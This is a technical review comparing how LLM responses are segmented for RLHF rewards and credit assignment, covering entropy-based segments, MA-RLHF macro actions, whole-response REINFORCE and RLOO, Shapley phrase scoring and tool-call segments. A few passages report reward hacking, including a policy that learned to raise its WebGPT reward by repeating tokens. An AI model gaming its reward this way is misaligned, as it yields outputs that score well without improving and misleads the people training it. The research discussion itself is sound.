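| Entropy, cutoff 1.75 | 31.05% | 34.53% | 2,257 | 34.0% |

Entropy segments came first on every measure of quality. Their length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was 3.2 percentage points higher than that of tokens, 4.0 higher than that of the whole response and 5.5 higher than that of punctuation. With 805 prompts, the difference between two win rates has a standard error of roughly 2.3 points, or less if both policies do well on the same prompts. The lead over punctuation is therefore fairly convincing on AlpacaEval, but the lead of 1.2 points on Arena-Hard could easily be chance.

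These error estimates cover only the variation that comes from the choice of prompts. The preprint gives one score for each policy and no spread across repeated training runs, so it is hard to tell how much the ranking depends on the random seed.

The results for cutting at punctuation are mixed. Yin and colleagues conclude that neither sentence nor token rewards generally improve on a whole-response reward. Yet the punctuation policy beat the whole-response policy by 1.5 points on Arena-Hard and by almost 4 on AlpacaEval before the length adjustment. It also wrote the longest answers, which explains why the adjustment hurt it. The problem with cutting at punctuation may be more that it encouraged long answers than that it failed to improve them.

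The other two starting models support entropy over tokens and whole responses.

| Starting model | Unit scored | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi3.1-mini, SFT version | Whole response | 19.39% | 19.5% |
| | Token | 22.48% | 23.2% |
| | Entropy | 26.19% | 28.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, SFT version | Whole response | 21.20% | 18.7% |
| | Token | 23.84% | 26.0% |
| | Entropy | 25.11% | 30.4% |

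Two more models gave the same ranking on both benchmarks, which is good evidence that scoring entropy segments works better than scoring single tokens or complete responses. But Yin and colleagues did not test the punctuation rule on either model, so the evidence for entropy over punctuation comes from one small model. They did not test a sentence rule that ignores commas on any model. They also released a policy trained with entropy segments from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, but the *meta-llama-3.1-segment-ppo Model Card* gives no benchmark scores.

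Entropy segments had no advantage over single tokens on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that Yin and colleagues used to check that training had not damaged other abilities. Phi3-mini Instruct scored 81.6 before training. After training, it scored 77.8 with the whole-response reward, 84.1 with punctuation segments, 86.7 with entropy segments and 87.3 with single tokens. Dividing the reward seems to have helped here.

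The boundary rule also has to be weighed against how the reward is spread inside each segment. Besides the even split of the main experiment, Yin and colleagues tried two alternatives with the entropy cutoff unchanged:

| Reward within a segment | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | Average characters | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split evenly among tokens | 31.05% | 2,257 | 34.0% |
| Given once, with zeros elsewhere | 25.98% | 2,666 | 39.1% |
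| Repeated in full for every token | 26.34% | 1,795 | 23.0% |

Arena-Hard scores vary by 16 points here, compared with 7 points across the four ways of dividing responses. Giving the reward once produced the best Arena-Hard score in the study, but its length-controlled AlpacaEval score was lower than that of the whole-response reward. Yin and colleagues attribute the differences in length to some very negative segment rewards, which discourage long answers. These penalties are diluted when the reward is given once and the other tokens get zero, and multiplied when the reward is repeated for each token.

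They report this test only for entropy segments. An even split may suit entropy segments better than punctuation segments, in which case part of entropy's lead comes from a setting chosen for entropy. The lead also depended on how they normalized rewards.

### Varying the cutoff

Yin and colleagues repeated the experiment on Phi3-mini with cutoffs of 1.5, 1.75, 2.0 and 2.25. In nats, these correspond to about 4.5, 5.8, 7.4 and 9.5 equally likely tokens. The lowest cutoff, which produces the shortest segments, gave the weakest policy. The other three produced segments averaging 10 to 22 tokens and gave much better policies.

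They explain the weak result at a cutoff of 1.5 by saying that shorter segments are less complete in meaning, which makes the reward model less accurate. The result fits that explanation, but a lower cutoff also produces more segments, gives the policy more separate rewards and changes how much text each reward covers. Any of these could have affected training.

Three neighbouring cutoffs all worked in the sweep, so the main result doesn't depend on having found exactly 1.75. But the only setting above 2.25 is the whole-response reward, where a segment is several hundred tokens long. Segments of 30, 50 or 100 tokens are untested and might do as well as segments of 22, or better.

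Yin and colleagues describe 10 to 22 tokens as about 3 to 7 words, which looks like a mistake. At three quarters of a word per token, 10 to 22 tokens are about 8 to 16 words. The token figures are probably the reliable ones, because the researchers plotted them.

The difference affects whether the experiment favours phrases of three to seven words or segments of 8 to 16 words, which can be clauses or short sentences. Yin and colleagues call their punctuation segments coarser than their entropy segments, but this isn't obvious when they cut at every comma and colon. The five punctuation segments in the bread answer average six tokens. On real responses, entropy segments may have been about as long as the punctuation segments they beat, or longer.

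The measured lengths also depend partly on training. They come from the trained policies' answers, and training with each cutoff produced a different policy. A policy that learns to write more predictable text will have longer segments at the same cutoff.

### What the coloured examples can show

Yin and colleagues print two passages, with each segment shaded by its reward, to support their claim that the segments are meaningful. They print the same passages alongside, scored by a token-level model. One passage is an ordinary explanation of Buddhism. The other explains earthquakes and then repeats its last sentence several times.

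In the Buddhism passage, the segments look like sensible phrases, and the segment-level model gives important ones higher rewards. The token-level model gives different rewards to parts of the same word, as in "Truths" and "meditation". In the earthquake passage, the segment-level model gives the repeated sentences consistently low rewards, while the token-level model still gives some of the repeated tokens high rewards.

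The examples show that the entropy rule can produce readable segments, and that a model trained only on whole-response preferences can learn to score repetition low. The even shading within words is weaker evidence than it looks. Every token in a segment is given the same colour, so a word that falls inside one segment would be shaded evenly whatever the reward model had learned.

Two passages are also too few to show how often the rule cuts in awkward places. To measure this, annotators could mark the units of meaning in a few hundred responses, and researchers could calculate an F1 score for the entropy cuts against those marks, as Frohmann and colleagues did for sentence boundaries. The passages also don't include scores for segments cut at punctuation, so it is unclear whether that simpler rule would have penalized the repetition just as consistently.

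### Alternatives to a fixed cutoff

A fixed cutoff has to be reset for each model because some models are more confident than others. Li and colleagues used 3.0 for one 7-billion-parameter model and 2.0 for another, and recommend adjusting the cutoff until a response has 5 to 10 segments. In practice, this means choosing the number of segments first and then using entropy to choose where they begin.

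Segments can also be very uneven in length. Most of a reasoning trace consists of low-entropy stretches, according to *Beyond High-Entropy Exploration* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), so a fixed cutoff could leave a long calculation in one piece and make several cuts in the few uncertain words before it.

Newer methods set the cutoff relative to each response. They come from reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, so they are evidence of how to build a segmenter rather than of what helps a reward model. *Segment-Aligned Policy Optimization for Multi-Modal Reasoning* cuts at a fixed percentage of each response's tokens, choosing those with the highest entropy. At 10%, the bread answer would get the same three cuts as with a cutoff of 2.25. The drawback is that a response with low entropy throughout gets as many cuts as an equally long one with many high-entropy tokens.

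*Harmony in Diversity* also uses a relative cutoff, but adds a maximum number of segments and a minimum length for each. *HISPO* (2026) smooths the entropies, keeps only local peaks above a chosen percentile and enforces a minimum distance between cuts, so a run of uncertain tokens tends to produce one boundary instead of several.

Text Technology Lab's *RTLLMEntropy (Entropy-based boundary detection)* considers a cut only after a full stop, question mark, exclamation mark or line break, which rules out fragments such as "so does". It compares the average entropy of the tokens before and after each of these points and, by default, cuts where the average falls most sharply. Yin and colleagues instead look for high entropy at a single token. The two rules will often choose different places, though they could agree where a new step begins with an uncertain word and continues predictably.

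*PRPO* (2026) limits the number of cuts most strictly. It takes the five most uncertain tokens in a response and discards some where necessary to keep cuts at least ten tokens apart. In the bread answer, this would rule out a cut before "Very", the most uncertain token, because only six tokens come before it. The limit of five applies to responses of any length, so the segments of a 3,000-token answer average at least 500 tokens.

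## The case for fixed-length windows, and for not cutting at all

The sentence and entropy rules are both meant to start a segment where something new begins in the text. MA-RLHF (Chai et al., October 2024, revised February 2025) usually groups every five or ten tokens, regardless of the text. The idea is that a policy learns faster when fewer decisions separate a choice from its reward. If that is what makes segments useful, any window of reasonable length will do, and boundaries need not match the ends of phrases or ideas. Taken further, the same idea favours a single segment covering the whole response.

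### How distance weakens the reward

PPO usually estimates advantages with generalized advantage estimation (GAE). Write $r_t$ for the reward at token $t$ and $V_t$ for the value model's prediction just before it. GAE works out how much each token changed expectations, $\delta_t$, and adds up these changes from token $t$ to the end, with less weight on distant ones:

$$\delta_t = r_t + V_{t+1} - V_t, \qquad \hat{A}_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T} \lambda^{k-t}\,\delta_k$$

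The response's score arrives at token $T$, so it enters the advantage of token $t$ multiplied by $\lambda^{T-t}$. Chai and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.95. The table gives this factor for the first token of a preferred response of average length in each of their three preference datasets: TL;DR (summaries of Reddit posts), HH-RLHF (conversations with an assistant) and WebGPT (answers to questions).

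| Dataset | Average tokens | One decision per token | One decision per five tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | 35 | 0.17 | 0.74 |
| HH-RLHF | 83 | 0.01 | 0.44 |
| WebGPT | 149 | 0.0005 | 0.23 |

*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) points out that the same factor shrinks the reward in the value model's training targets, so the value model also learns little about early tokens.

With a perfect value model, the distance between a token and the reward would do no harm. A good token would raise the predicted value at once and get its credit from that rise. *TPPO* (2026) shows that the advantages would then be correct even with $\lambda = 0$. Grouping tokens should therefore help most when the value model is poor.

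Setting $\lambda$ to 1 also removes the decay, which leaves little for grouping to improve. Chai and colleagues argue that replacing $T$ tokens with $T/n$ groups reduces the variance of the policy gradient, which they write as a sum over actions of $\nabla \log \pi$ times the response's reward. But the log probability of a group is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities, so this gradient is the same for 35 tokens as for seven groups of five. Any benefit must come from the advantage estimates or PPO's clipping.

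Setting $\lambda$ to 1 also has risks. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes PPO as unstable at that setting in small experiments on mathematics problems, where it needed many more steps to shorten the responses than it did with a lower $\lambda$.

### How MA-RLHF groups tokens

Chai and colleagues call their groups of tokens macro actions, a term from older work on planning. The policy in MA-RLHF still writes one token at a time from its usual vocabulary. A stopping rule then divides the finished response into macro actions, and training proceeds in four steps:

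1. The reward model scores the complete response, and each token incurs its usual KL penalty.
2. The value model predicts a value at every token, and the algorithm averages these values within each macro action.
3. GAE runs over macro actions instead of tokens and gives each one a single advantage.
4. PPO updates the policy as if each macro action were one choice.

The boundaries have no effect on the reward model, so good results with five-token windows don't show that a reward model could usefully score five tokens at a time.

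Grouping tokens doesn't change the goal of training either. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that, without discounting, the total reward is the same whether it is summed over tokens or over macro actions.

For the last step, Chai and colleagues multiply the probability ratios of all the tokens in a macro action $\omega$:

$$\rho_\omega = \prod_{t \in \omega} \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

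The clipping range is 0.2. If an update makes each of five tokens 5% more likely, their joint ratio is $1.05^5 \approx 1.28$, which is above the limit of 1.2, so further increases no longer raise the objective. Each token's own ratio would be only 1.05. The same clipping range is therefore stricter for a group whose tokens all move in the same direction than for single tokens.

However, the code in the paper's appendix doesn't multiply the ratios. It clips each token's ratio separately, and the tokens in a macro action share only their advantage. If the experiments ran on this code, their results come from shared advantages over a shorter horizon, and the joint ratio is untested.

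The averaging in the second step is also questionable because values predicted partway through a window already reflect some of the choices the advantage is meant to evaluate. Chai and colleagues tried using only the value at the last token of each window. Averaging produced higher reward scores, but using the last token's value led to higher GPT-4 ratings for consistency and fluency.

### Four stopping rules

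| Rule | Where a macro action ends |
|---|---|
| Fixed length | After every $n$ tokens |
| Random length | After 2, 3, 5 or 10 tokens, in shuffled order |
| Parse tree | At the end of a phrase of at most five tokens |
| Perplexity | Before a token that raises the perplexity of the response so far |

The random rule uses each length three times, which covers 60 tokens, and puts any remaining tokens into one last group. That seldom matters for a 35-token summary, but an average HH-RLHF response would end with a group of more than 20 tokens.

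The parse-tree rule parses the response grammatically and divides phrases until they are short enough. Single tokens, such as punctuation marks, join the group before them. The last sentence of the bread answer would become "Next time, / stir it into warm water and / wait for foam." When the parser and the policy tokenize the text differently, the method falls back on ordinary PPO.

Perplexity rises when a token's surprisal is above the average so far. If the first three tokens have surprisals of 2, 1 and 3, the running average goes from 2 to 1.5 and back to 2, so the third token starts a new macro action. Unlike the entropy rule of Yin and colleagues, this rule depends on which token the policy sampled.

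Chai and colleagues compared the four rules on TL;DR with Google's small Gemma 2B model. All four beat ordinary PPO, and fixed and random lengths reached the highest reward scores. In GPT-4's ratings, random lengths scored highest on relevance, coherence and consistency, and the perplexity rule scored highest on fluency. The success of random lengths is the best evidence that boundaries need no linguistic basis, because lengths are chosen without regard to where phrases begin or end.

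In further tests, the parse tree did slightly better than fixed windows on two tasks. On APPS, a set of programming problems, the score is the percentage solved at the first attempt, and the fixed windows are ten tokens long instead of five.

| Task and measure | Ordinary PPO | Fixed length | Parse tree | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, reward score | 0.83 | 1.40 | 1.37 | 1.27 |
| TL;DR, GPT-4 win rate over PPO | | 78% | 78% | 72% |
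| HH-RLHF, reward score | 1.31 | 1.55 | 1.64 | not tested |
| HH-RLHF, GPT-4 win rate over PPO | | 58% | 62% | not tested |
| APPS, problems solved | 4.92% | 5.45% | 5.56% | 5.26% |

Chai and colleagues have only thin evidence for their conclusion that linguistic information helps. The two win rates on HH-RLHF differ by two responses out of 50, and the APPS scores by five or six problems out of 5,000. Most of the improvement over PPO comes with fixed windows, which use no linguistic information.

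### From three tokens to the whole response

The fixed-length rule has one setting, the window length $n$ in tokens. At $n = 1$ it is ordinary PPO, and when $n$ is larger than any response, the whole response is one macro action. Chai and colleagues tried windows of 3, 5 and 10 tokens and the whole response, and each gave higher reward scores than ordinary PPO on both TL;DR and HH-RLHF. The whole response scored highest on TL;DR, and 10-token windows scored highest on HH-RLHF.

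A shorter window of five tokens gave the best balance of relevance, coherence and consistency in GPT-4's ratings of the summaries. Chai and colleagues explain that very long macro actions reduce fine control over the text, and they recommend five or ten tokens.

An example in their appendix suggests another reason why the reward model and GPT-4 disagreed. The post to be summarized is about an overweight ten-year-old cat. Ordinary PPO produced a summary of 35 words in three sentences, which wrongly claims that male and female cats are both affected. Training with the whole response as one macro action produced a single run-on sentence of 74 words. It mentions "another cat same age and weight as her and completely normal weight", though the other cat is a year younger. The longer summary includes more details from the post, and a reward model may score it higher for that even if it is hard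 to read. One example can't establish this, but it is a reason to distrust the reward scores that ranked whole-response training first.

### How large is the gain?

With five-token windows, Gemma 2B took 1,700 updates on TL;DR to match the reward score that ordinary PPO reached after 3,700. On HH-RLHF the 2B model needed 3,100 steps instead of 5,100, and the 7B model 2,600 instead of 5,400. Chai and colleagues summarize this as learning 1.7 to 2 times faster, at no extra cost per step. The final scores were higher too:

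| Task | Model | Reward, PPO | Reward, MA-RLHF | GPT-4 win rate | Human win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | 2B | 0.84 | 1.41 | 78% | 74% |
| TL;DR | 7B | 1.90 | 2.47 | 86% | 69% |
| HH-RLHF | 2B | 1.31 | 1.55 | 58% | 52% |
| HH-RLHF | 7B | 1.05 | 1.24 | 72% | 56% |

Chai and colleagues describe the first gain as 68%, but a percentage means little because the zero point of a reward score is arbitrary. The difference between scores is more informative because, under the Bradley-Terry model, it determines the probability that a person prefers the higher-scoring response. A difference of 0.57 corresponds to a 64% chance, and a difference of 0.24 to a 56% chance.

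The reward scores come from the same reward model that trained the policy, so they can rise without any improvement in the text. That happened on WebGPT, where the policy learned late in training to raise its score by repeating tokens, and Chai and colleagues had to stop training early. The win rates don't depend on the reward model, but they come from 50 responses per task, so a rate near 50% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. The gain on TL;DR is too large to be chance, but the human judgements on HH-RLHF are compatible with no gain. Three annotators judged the 7B responses on these two tasks, but only one judged the 2B responses. On TL;DR, GPT-4 agreed with the human choice only 58% of the time for the 2B model and 64% for the 7B model.

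Another problem with the 7B result on TL;DR is that MA-RLHF and ordinary PPO may have used different KL coefficients. MA-RLHF was unstable at 0.05, so Chai and colleagues lowered the coefficient to 0.01, but it is unclear whether they did the same for PPO. If they didn't, the MA-RLHF policy was freer to move away from the SFT model to increase its reward.

Programming provides better evidence because the reward comes from running the code against tests, not from a learned reward model. The 7B model solved 9.48% of the APPS problems on the first attempt with MA-RLHF and 6.98% with ordinary PPO. With 5,000 problems, that gap is much too large to be explained by the choice of problems.

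The preference tasks don't fit the horizon argument very well. Distance should hurt most in long responses, but the gain was largest on TL;DR, which has the shortest responses. The gain was close to zero on WebGPT, where the 2B model's score rose by 0.02 and the 7B model's by 0.05. This is only a mild objection, because reward scales differ between tasks and the WebGPT reward model was probably weak.

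Chai and colleagues also found that the advantages had a smaller $L_2$ norm (the square root of the sum of squares) and took this as a sign of less noisy updates. But reducing the number of advantages to a fifth, while keeping their size the same, would make the norm $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.2$ times smaller. Unless they corrected for this, some of the drop may come from having fewer advantages.

No one seems to have published an independent replication of the sweep over $n$. *ARCA* (2026) cites MA-RLHF as evidence that the unit of optimization matters as much as the definition of the reward, but doesn't retest it.

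### The case for one action per response

Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, argue that RLHF should treat the whole response as one action, because each new context is just the previous one plus the chosen token, and the only reward apart from the KL penalty comes at the end. They conclude that the algorithm needs only a prompt, a response and a score, without values for unfinished responses.

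Ahmadian and colleagues argue that the standard objection to learning from a single score, that it is too noisy, applies to policies trained from a weak start but not to an SFT model, which already puts most of its probability on a few sensible tokens. To test this, they trained Llama 7B on HH-RLHF with PPO and four values of $\lambda$. A lower $\lambda$ reduces noise but increases the bias from the value model's errors. Reward was highest at $\lambda = 1$ and fell at each lower value (0.95, 0.5 and 0). Clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and removing it did no harm.

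They then compared four algorithms. Vanilla policy gradient works token by token like PPO, but with $\lambda = 1$ and no clipping. REINFORCE treats the whole response as one action and subtracts a running average of past rewards from its reward. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) samples several responses to each prompt and subtracts from each reward the average of the others. For example, if four responses score 2, 1, 1 and 0, the best has an advantage of $2 - 2/3 \approx 1.33$. The figures are win rates against the reference responses in each dataset, as judged by GPT-4.

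| Algorithm | Unit of action | TL;DR, Pythia 6.9B | HH-RLHF, Pythia 6.9B | HH-RLHF, Llama 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Token | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| Vanilla policy gradient | Token | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
| REINFORCE | Whole response | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| RLOO, four samples | Whole response | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |

The step from vanilla policy gradient to REINFORCE replaces tokens with whole responses, and it brings the smallest gain in every column, at 0.3, 1.5 and 3.0 percentage points. With 1,000 test prompts, the difference between two win rates has a standard error of about 2 points. Much more of the improvement came from dropping PPO's settings and from comparing several responses to the same prompt. The results support the claim that modelling partial responses is unnecessary, but they don't show that it does much harm.

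PPO was also a weak baseline. On HH-RLHF, the Llama policy trained with PPO wrote answers averaging 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO, which suggests that something went wrong in the PPO training.

These results may explain part of MA-RLHF's success. Chai and colleagues ran both methods with $\lambda = 0.95$, so grouping tokens reduced a decay that $\lambda = 1$ would have removed. They didn't include ordinary PPO with $\lambda = 1$, which would have tested this explanation. In their TL;DR experiments, RLOO scored 0.81, close to PPO's 0.83 and well below the 1.40 for five-token windows. That counts against Ahmadian and colleagues' position, though RLOO used PPO's learning rate, which may not have suited it. RLOO's low score is also hard to reconcile with the sweep over $n$, where treating the whole response as one action gave the highest reward score. Evidently the value model and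 the details of the update mattered as well as the size of the action.

*Back to Basics* argues for treating the whole response as one action. That makes sense when the only reward arrives at the end, but it doesn't show whether one reward is enough. Ahmadian and colleagues list rewards for partial responses, which a segment-level reward model supplies, among the things they didn't test. Yin and colleagues found that rewarding entropy-based segments worked better than rewarding the whole response with all three of their starting models.

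Equal credit can also fail when parts of the text serve different purposes. *Resolving Action Bottleneck* (2026) studies agents that reason at length before each action, so only 4% of their tokens belong to actions. If every token gets equal credit, the reasoning tokens dominate the update. Reweighting the tokens raised success rates by up to 65.2 percentage points over PPO. The agents still received one reward per task, so a single reward can work much better when credit is divided unevenly among the tokens.

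### What recent models use

Group sequence policy optimization (GSPO), a 2025 algorithm, follows the principle that the unit of optimization should match the unit of reward, as *SignalReasoner* (2026) summarizes it. GSPO gives each response one advantage and one ratio, the geometric mean of the token ratios. Taking the mean keeps the ratio from compounding over long responses. If 500 tokens each become 1% more likely, the product of their ratios is about 145, but the geometric mean is 1.01. MA-RLHF's formula has no such correction, and *AcceRL* (2026) criticizes plain products in robot control because they fluctuate wildly.

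By this principle, MA-RLHF is an awkward compromise, because its five-token actions are far smaller than the whole response its reward covers. But the principle would favour segment-level updates if the reward were segment-level, so it isn't a general argument for whole responses.

Chai and colleagues worked at Baidu, but the published objective for Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 model has no macro actions. The *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes one ratio and one advantage per response, as in GSPO. Baidu's generation and training software compute slightly different probabilities, so the algorithm leaves out text on which they disagree too much. Leaving out whole responses made the policy's entropy collapse early in training, so for this step the team switched to a finer unit and left out single tokens.

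Other recent reports describe rewarding complete outputs. Most use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several responses to a prompt and gives every token in a response the same advantage. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a variant of GRPO with programmatic checks and no learned reward model. *Marco DeepResearch* (2026) uses a fast language model to judge every outcome and a stronger one for uncertain cases. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), a judge rates each response on separate criteria, and the reward is a weighted sum of the ratings. This divides the judgement by criterion instead of by position, so it needs no segment boundaries.

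*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) also drops the conventional reward model. The policy itself judges responses using rubrics, and GRPO trains a set of specialist models. The final model then learns to match the specialists' next-token probabilities on text it has written, so the specialists provide feedback at every token without any segments.

A DeepSeek report on its R1 model, quoted in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), gives three reasons for avoiding step-level rewards: steps in general reasoning are hard to define, it is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct, and a learned reward for steps invites reward hacking. Fixed windows avoid having to define a step, and training on whole-response preferences avoids having to label each one. Neither prevents reward hacking, which Chai and colleagues ran into with a reward model that scored only complete responses.

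## The case for cutting by meaning or function

Steps may be hard to define, but some researchers want each boundary to fall where a unit of meaning or function ends. Neither punctuation nor a token count guarantees this. *Adaptive Segment-level Reward* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "A bee is a kind of fruit, which is incorrect". Cutting at the comma isolates the false statement, so a reward model that processes text from left to right has to score it before reaching the correction. Cutting only at full stops solves this case, but would fail if the correction came in the next sentence.

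### Four kinds of unit

Phrases come from a syntactic parse, a tree that groups words into phrases and phrases into clauses. Elementary discourse units are the smallest pieces of text linked to another piece by a relation such as cause or contrast, and most are clauses. Topic segments are usually longer. *Topic Segmentation Using Generative Language Models* (Mackenzie, Shah and Frenett, 2026) defines a topic segment as a self-contained passage about one thing and allows boundaries only between sentences. A functional unit does a particular job, such as calling a tool or stating an answer.

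The bread answer contains no tool call, but its first sentence states an answer to the question.

| Unit | Segments | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase | 8 | Your yeast / was probably dead. / Very hot water / kills it, / and so does age. / Next time, / stir it into warm water / and wait for foam. |
| Elementary discourse unit | 5 | Your yeast was probably dead. / Very hot water kills it, / and so does age. / Next time, stir it into warm water / and wait for foam. |
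| Topic segment | 2 | Your yeast was probably dead. Very hot water kills it, and so does age. / Next time, stir it into warm water and wait for foam. |
| Stated answer | 2 | Your yeast was probably dead. / Very hot water kills it, and so does age. Next time, stir it into warm water and wait for foam. |

The phrase cuts are one choice among several, because a parse tree can be cut at any depth. The discourse units follow the argument, from two possible causes of the dead yeast to two instructions in order. Three of the four discourse cuts are also punctuation cuts, but the punctuation rule separates "Next time," from its instruction and misses the start of the second instruction because no comma comes before it.

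If "hot" became "cold", discourse units would confine the penalty as narrowly as the punctuation rule does, while topic segments would spread it over all 17 tokens of the diagnosis. A unit of meaning or function can be as short as a phrase or as long as a page, so the principle doesn't determine how long a segment should be.

### Phrases and the cost of scoring them

Cao and colleagues chose their segments partly to save computing time. An exact Shapley value requires a score for every combination of segments, and $N$ segments have $2^N$ combinations. The bread answer has about a billion combinations of tokens, 256 of phrases and eight of sentences. To reduce the number of scores further, they use an approximation called the Owen value. They arrange the segments in nested groups, try different combinations within a segment's own group, and include or leave out every other group as a whole.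 The number of scores then grows with the square of $N$ instead of exponentially.

Another reason to prefer phrases may be that their scores are easier to interpret, as an example from a film-review task suggests. The policy continued "While some scenes were" with "initially disturbing to sit through". Token-level scoring gave "sit" −1.8 and "disturbing" only −0.5, though nothing is wrong with the word "sit". The scores of the four tokens in "disturbing to sit through" add up to −3.2, which makes sense as a score for the whole phrase.

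One experiment compared phrases with single tokens as segments, using TL;DR summaries and a policy with one billion parameters. Both led to similar rewards during training, but 1,000 training steps took 7 GPU-hours with phrases and 48 with tokens. Each figure comes from a single run because the token version took too much compute to repeat. Phrases saved a lot of time without an obvious loss in reward, but segments of the same length cut without a parser might have saved just as much.

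Cao and colleagues didn't compare phrases with sentences. They used sentences only for longer responses, so differences between their tasks can't rank the two.

Their main results are better evidence for dividing the reward by contribution than for any particular choice of boundary. On TL;DR, the final reward was 1.60 with the whole score given at the end, 1.68 with an equal share given to every token, and 4.35 with shares based on Shapley values. A judge model preferred the Shapley policy's summaries to those of the policy rewarded only at the end 61.2% of the time.

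### Cutting where the reward jumps

Li and colleagues say that they divide text by meaning. They use a reward model to score every token and start a new segment at each "pivot token", where the reward differs sharply from that of the token before. They don't use a parser or a topic model, so the segments follow meaning only as far as these rewards do. Because the method needs token rewards to place boundaries, anyone using it to build a segment-level reward model would first have to train a token-level one.

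Their argument for intermediate segments is that token rewards are noisy, with a variance 10 to 100 times that of whole-response rewards, while a long segment averages good and bad tokens together. They combine the two problems in one formula:

$$\text{error} = \underbrace{\sum_{k}\sum_{t \in a_k}(R_k - r_t)^2}_{\text{spread within segments}} + \underbrace{K c^2}_{\text{noise}}$$

Here $r_t$ is the true reward of token $t$, $R_k$ is the reward of the segment $a_k$ that contains it, and $c^2$ is the noise that each of the $K$ segments adds. Suppose six tokens have true rewards of 1, 1, 1, −1, −1 and −1, each segment's reward is the average of its tokens' true rewards, and $c^2$ is 0.5.

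| Segments | Spread within segments | Noise | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for all six tokens | 6 | 0.5 | 6.5 |
| One per token | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Two, cut after the third token | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Two, cut after the second token | 3 | 1 | 4 |

One well-placed cut gives the smallest error, but moving it by one token makes the error larger than scoring every token separately would. This is a clear argument for placing cuts carefully, though it assumes that short segments are no noisier than long ones and that every token has a true reward, which is doubtful for fragments such as "cod".

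Li and colleagues use the segments as a filter. In a preferred response, the policy learns only from the parts whose reward is above a baseline. In a rejected response, it learns only from the parts at or below the baseline. They apply this mask to three training methods:

- In PPO, it removes the masked parts from the objective.
- Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The mask stops DPO from making sound passages less likely because they appeared in a rejected response.
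- Rejection sampling fine-tunes the policy on the best of several sampled responses, and the mask leaves out their weak parts.

If the bread answer with "cold" in it still won its comparison, the mask would keep the policy from learning the false claim. But the policy wouldn't learn to avoid the claim either, whereas a segment-level reward model could give the claim a negative reward.

Small fluctuations in token rewards could create many tiny segments. To prevent this, Li and colleagues borrow an idea from the Schmitt trigger, an electronic switch that changes state only when its input goes well past a threshold. But their formula labels any token near the baseline neutral, regardless of what came before. With a baseline of 0, a neutral band of 0.2 on each side, and token rewards of 0.5, −0.1, 0.4, 0.1 and −0.5, a Schmitt trigger would produce two segments, a plain threshold at 0 would produce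 four, and the formula produces five.

They tested the mask on Qwen2-7B-instruct and averaged scores over 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. The original model averaged 79.45.

| Training method | Without the mask | With the mask |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 80.26 | 81.10 |
| PPO | 79.23 | 80.44 |
| Rejection sampling | 78.61 | 80.52 |

The mask adds 1.3 points on average, but a few benchmarks account for much of this. With PPO, over 40% of the gain comes from solving about ten more problems on HumanEval, a small programming test. With DPO, over 60% comes from a set of hard reasoning tasks on which DPO without the mask had made the model worse. Part of the benefit may therefore be that the mask limits damage. Human annotators and GPT-4 also compared the trained policies with the original model on 1,000 other prompts. Training with the mask reached a win rate of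 86%, over 10 points higher than training without it.

These experiments compare training with and without the mask. They support ignoring the parts of a response that disagree with the overall verdict, but they don't show that reward jumps are the right places to cut, because no run applied the mask to sentences or five-token windows.

Li and colleagues also report that a reward model trained on punctuation-based steps was less accurate on general tasks than one trained on whole responses. The labels may be part of the reason. In the two examples they print from their general-purpose data, most sentences get the same score on most criteria, which leaves a reward model little to learn about individual sentences.

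### Tool calls and stated answers

Functional boundaries are easiest to find when the policy has to mark them anyway. In *Knowing When to Ask*, Kumar, Wu and Suley (2026) train models to use a search engine and run Python code, and divide each attempt into three kinds of segment. An "invoke" segment contains some reasoning and the code that calls a tool. An "assimilate" segment extracts what matters from the tool's output, and this extract replaces the output in the model's context. A "commit" segment gives the final answer. An attempt with two tool calls therefore has five segments.

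The method, called CARL, replaces the preference reward model with a verifiable reward, which is 1 if the final answer matches the known one and 0 otherwise. A value model estimates the chance of success at each boundary, and a segment's advantage is the change in that estimate. The 2025 sentence-level reward model subtracts prefix scores in the same way. In one failed attempt to find a film director's date of birth, the search had an advantage of +0.28 because it found the right passage, and the extract had an advantage of −0.22 because it left out the year.

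Kumar and colleagues also moved the boundaries without changing their number. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model three times under each condition, using a value model trained on that condition's boundaries. The scores are average accuracies on five question-answering benchmarks.

| Boundaries | Average score |
|---|---|
| Tool events | 48.0 |
| Tool events, with invoke and assimilate merged | 46.0 |
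| The same number of cuts, at newlines | 43.6 |
| The same number of cuts, at random tokens | 42.2 |
| None, with an advantage for every token | 40.4 |

Few experiments on segment boundaries are this well controlled. Kumar and colleagues caution that the newline and random cuts also remove the boundary between calling a tool and using its output. But deliberately merging those two segments lowered performance by only 2.0 points, compared with 5.8 for random cuts, so losing that boundary probably explains only part of the difference.

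The result may not carry over to ordinary answers. A tool's output adds new information, so the chance of success can change abruptly when it arrives, and nothing comparable happens between two sentences of advice. The value model also made mistakes at these clear boundaries. Its estimate should have fallen in all 86 cases where the tool found the answer but the extract left it out, but it fell in only 62.

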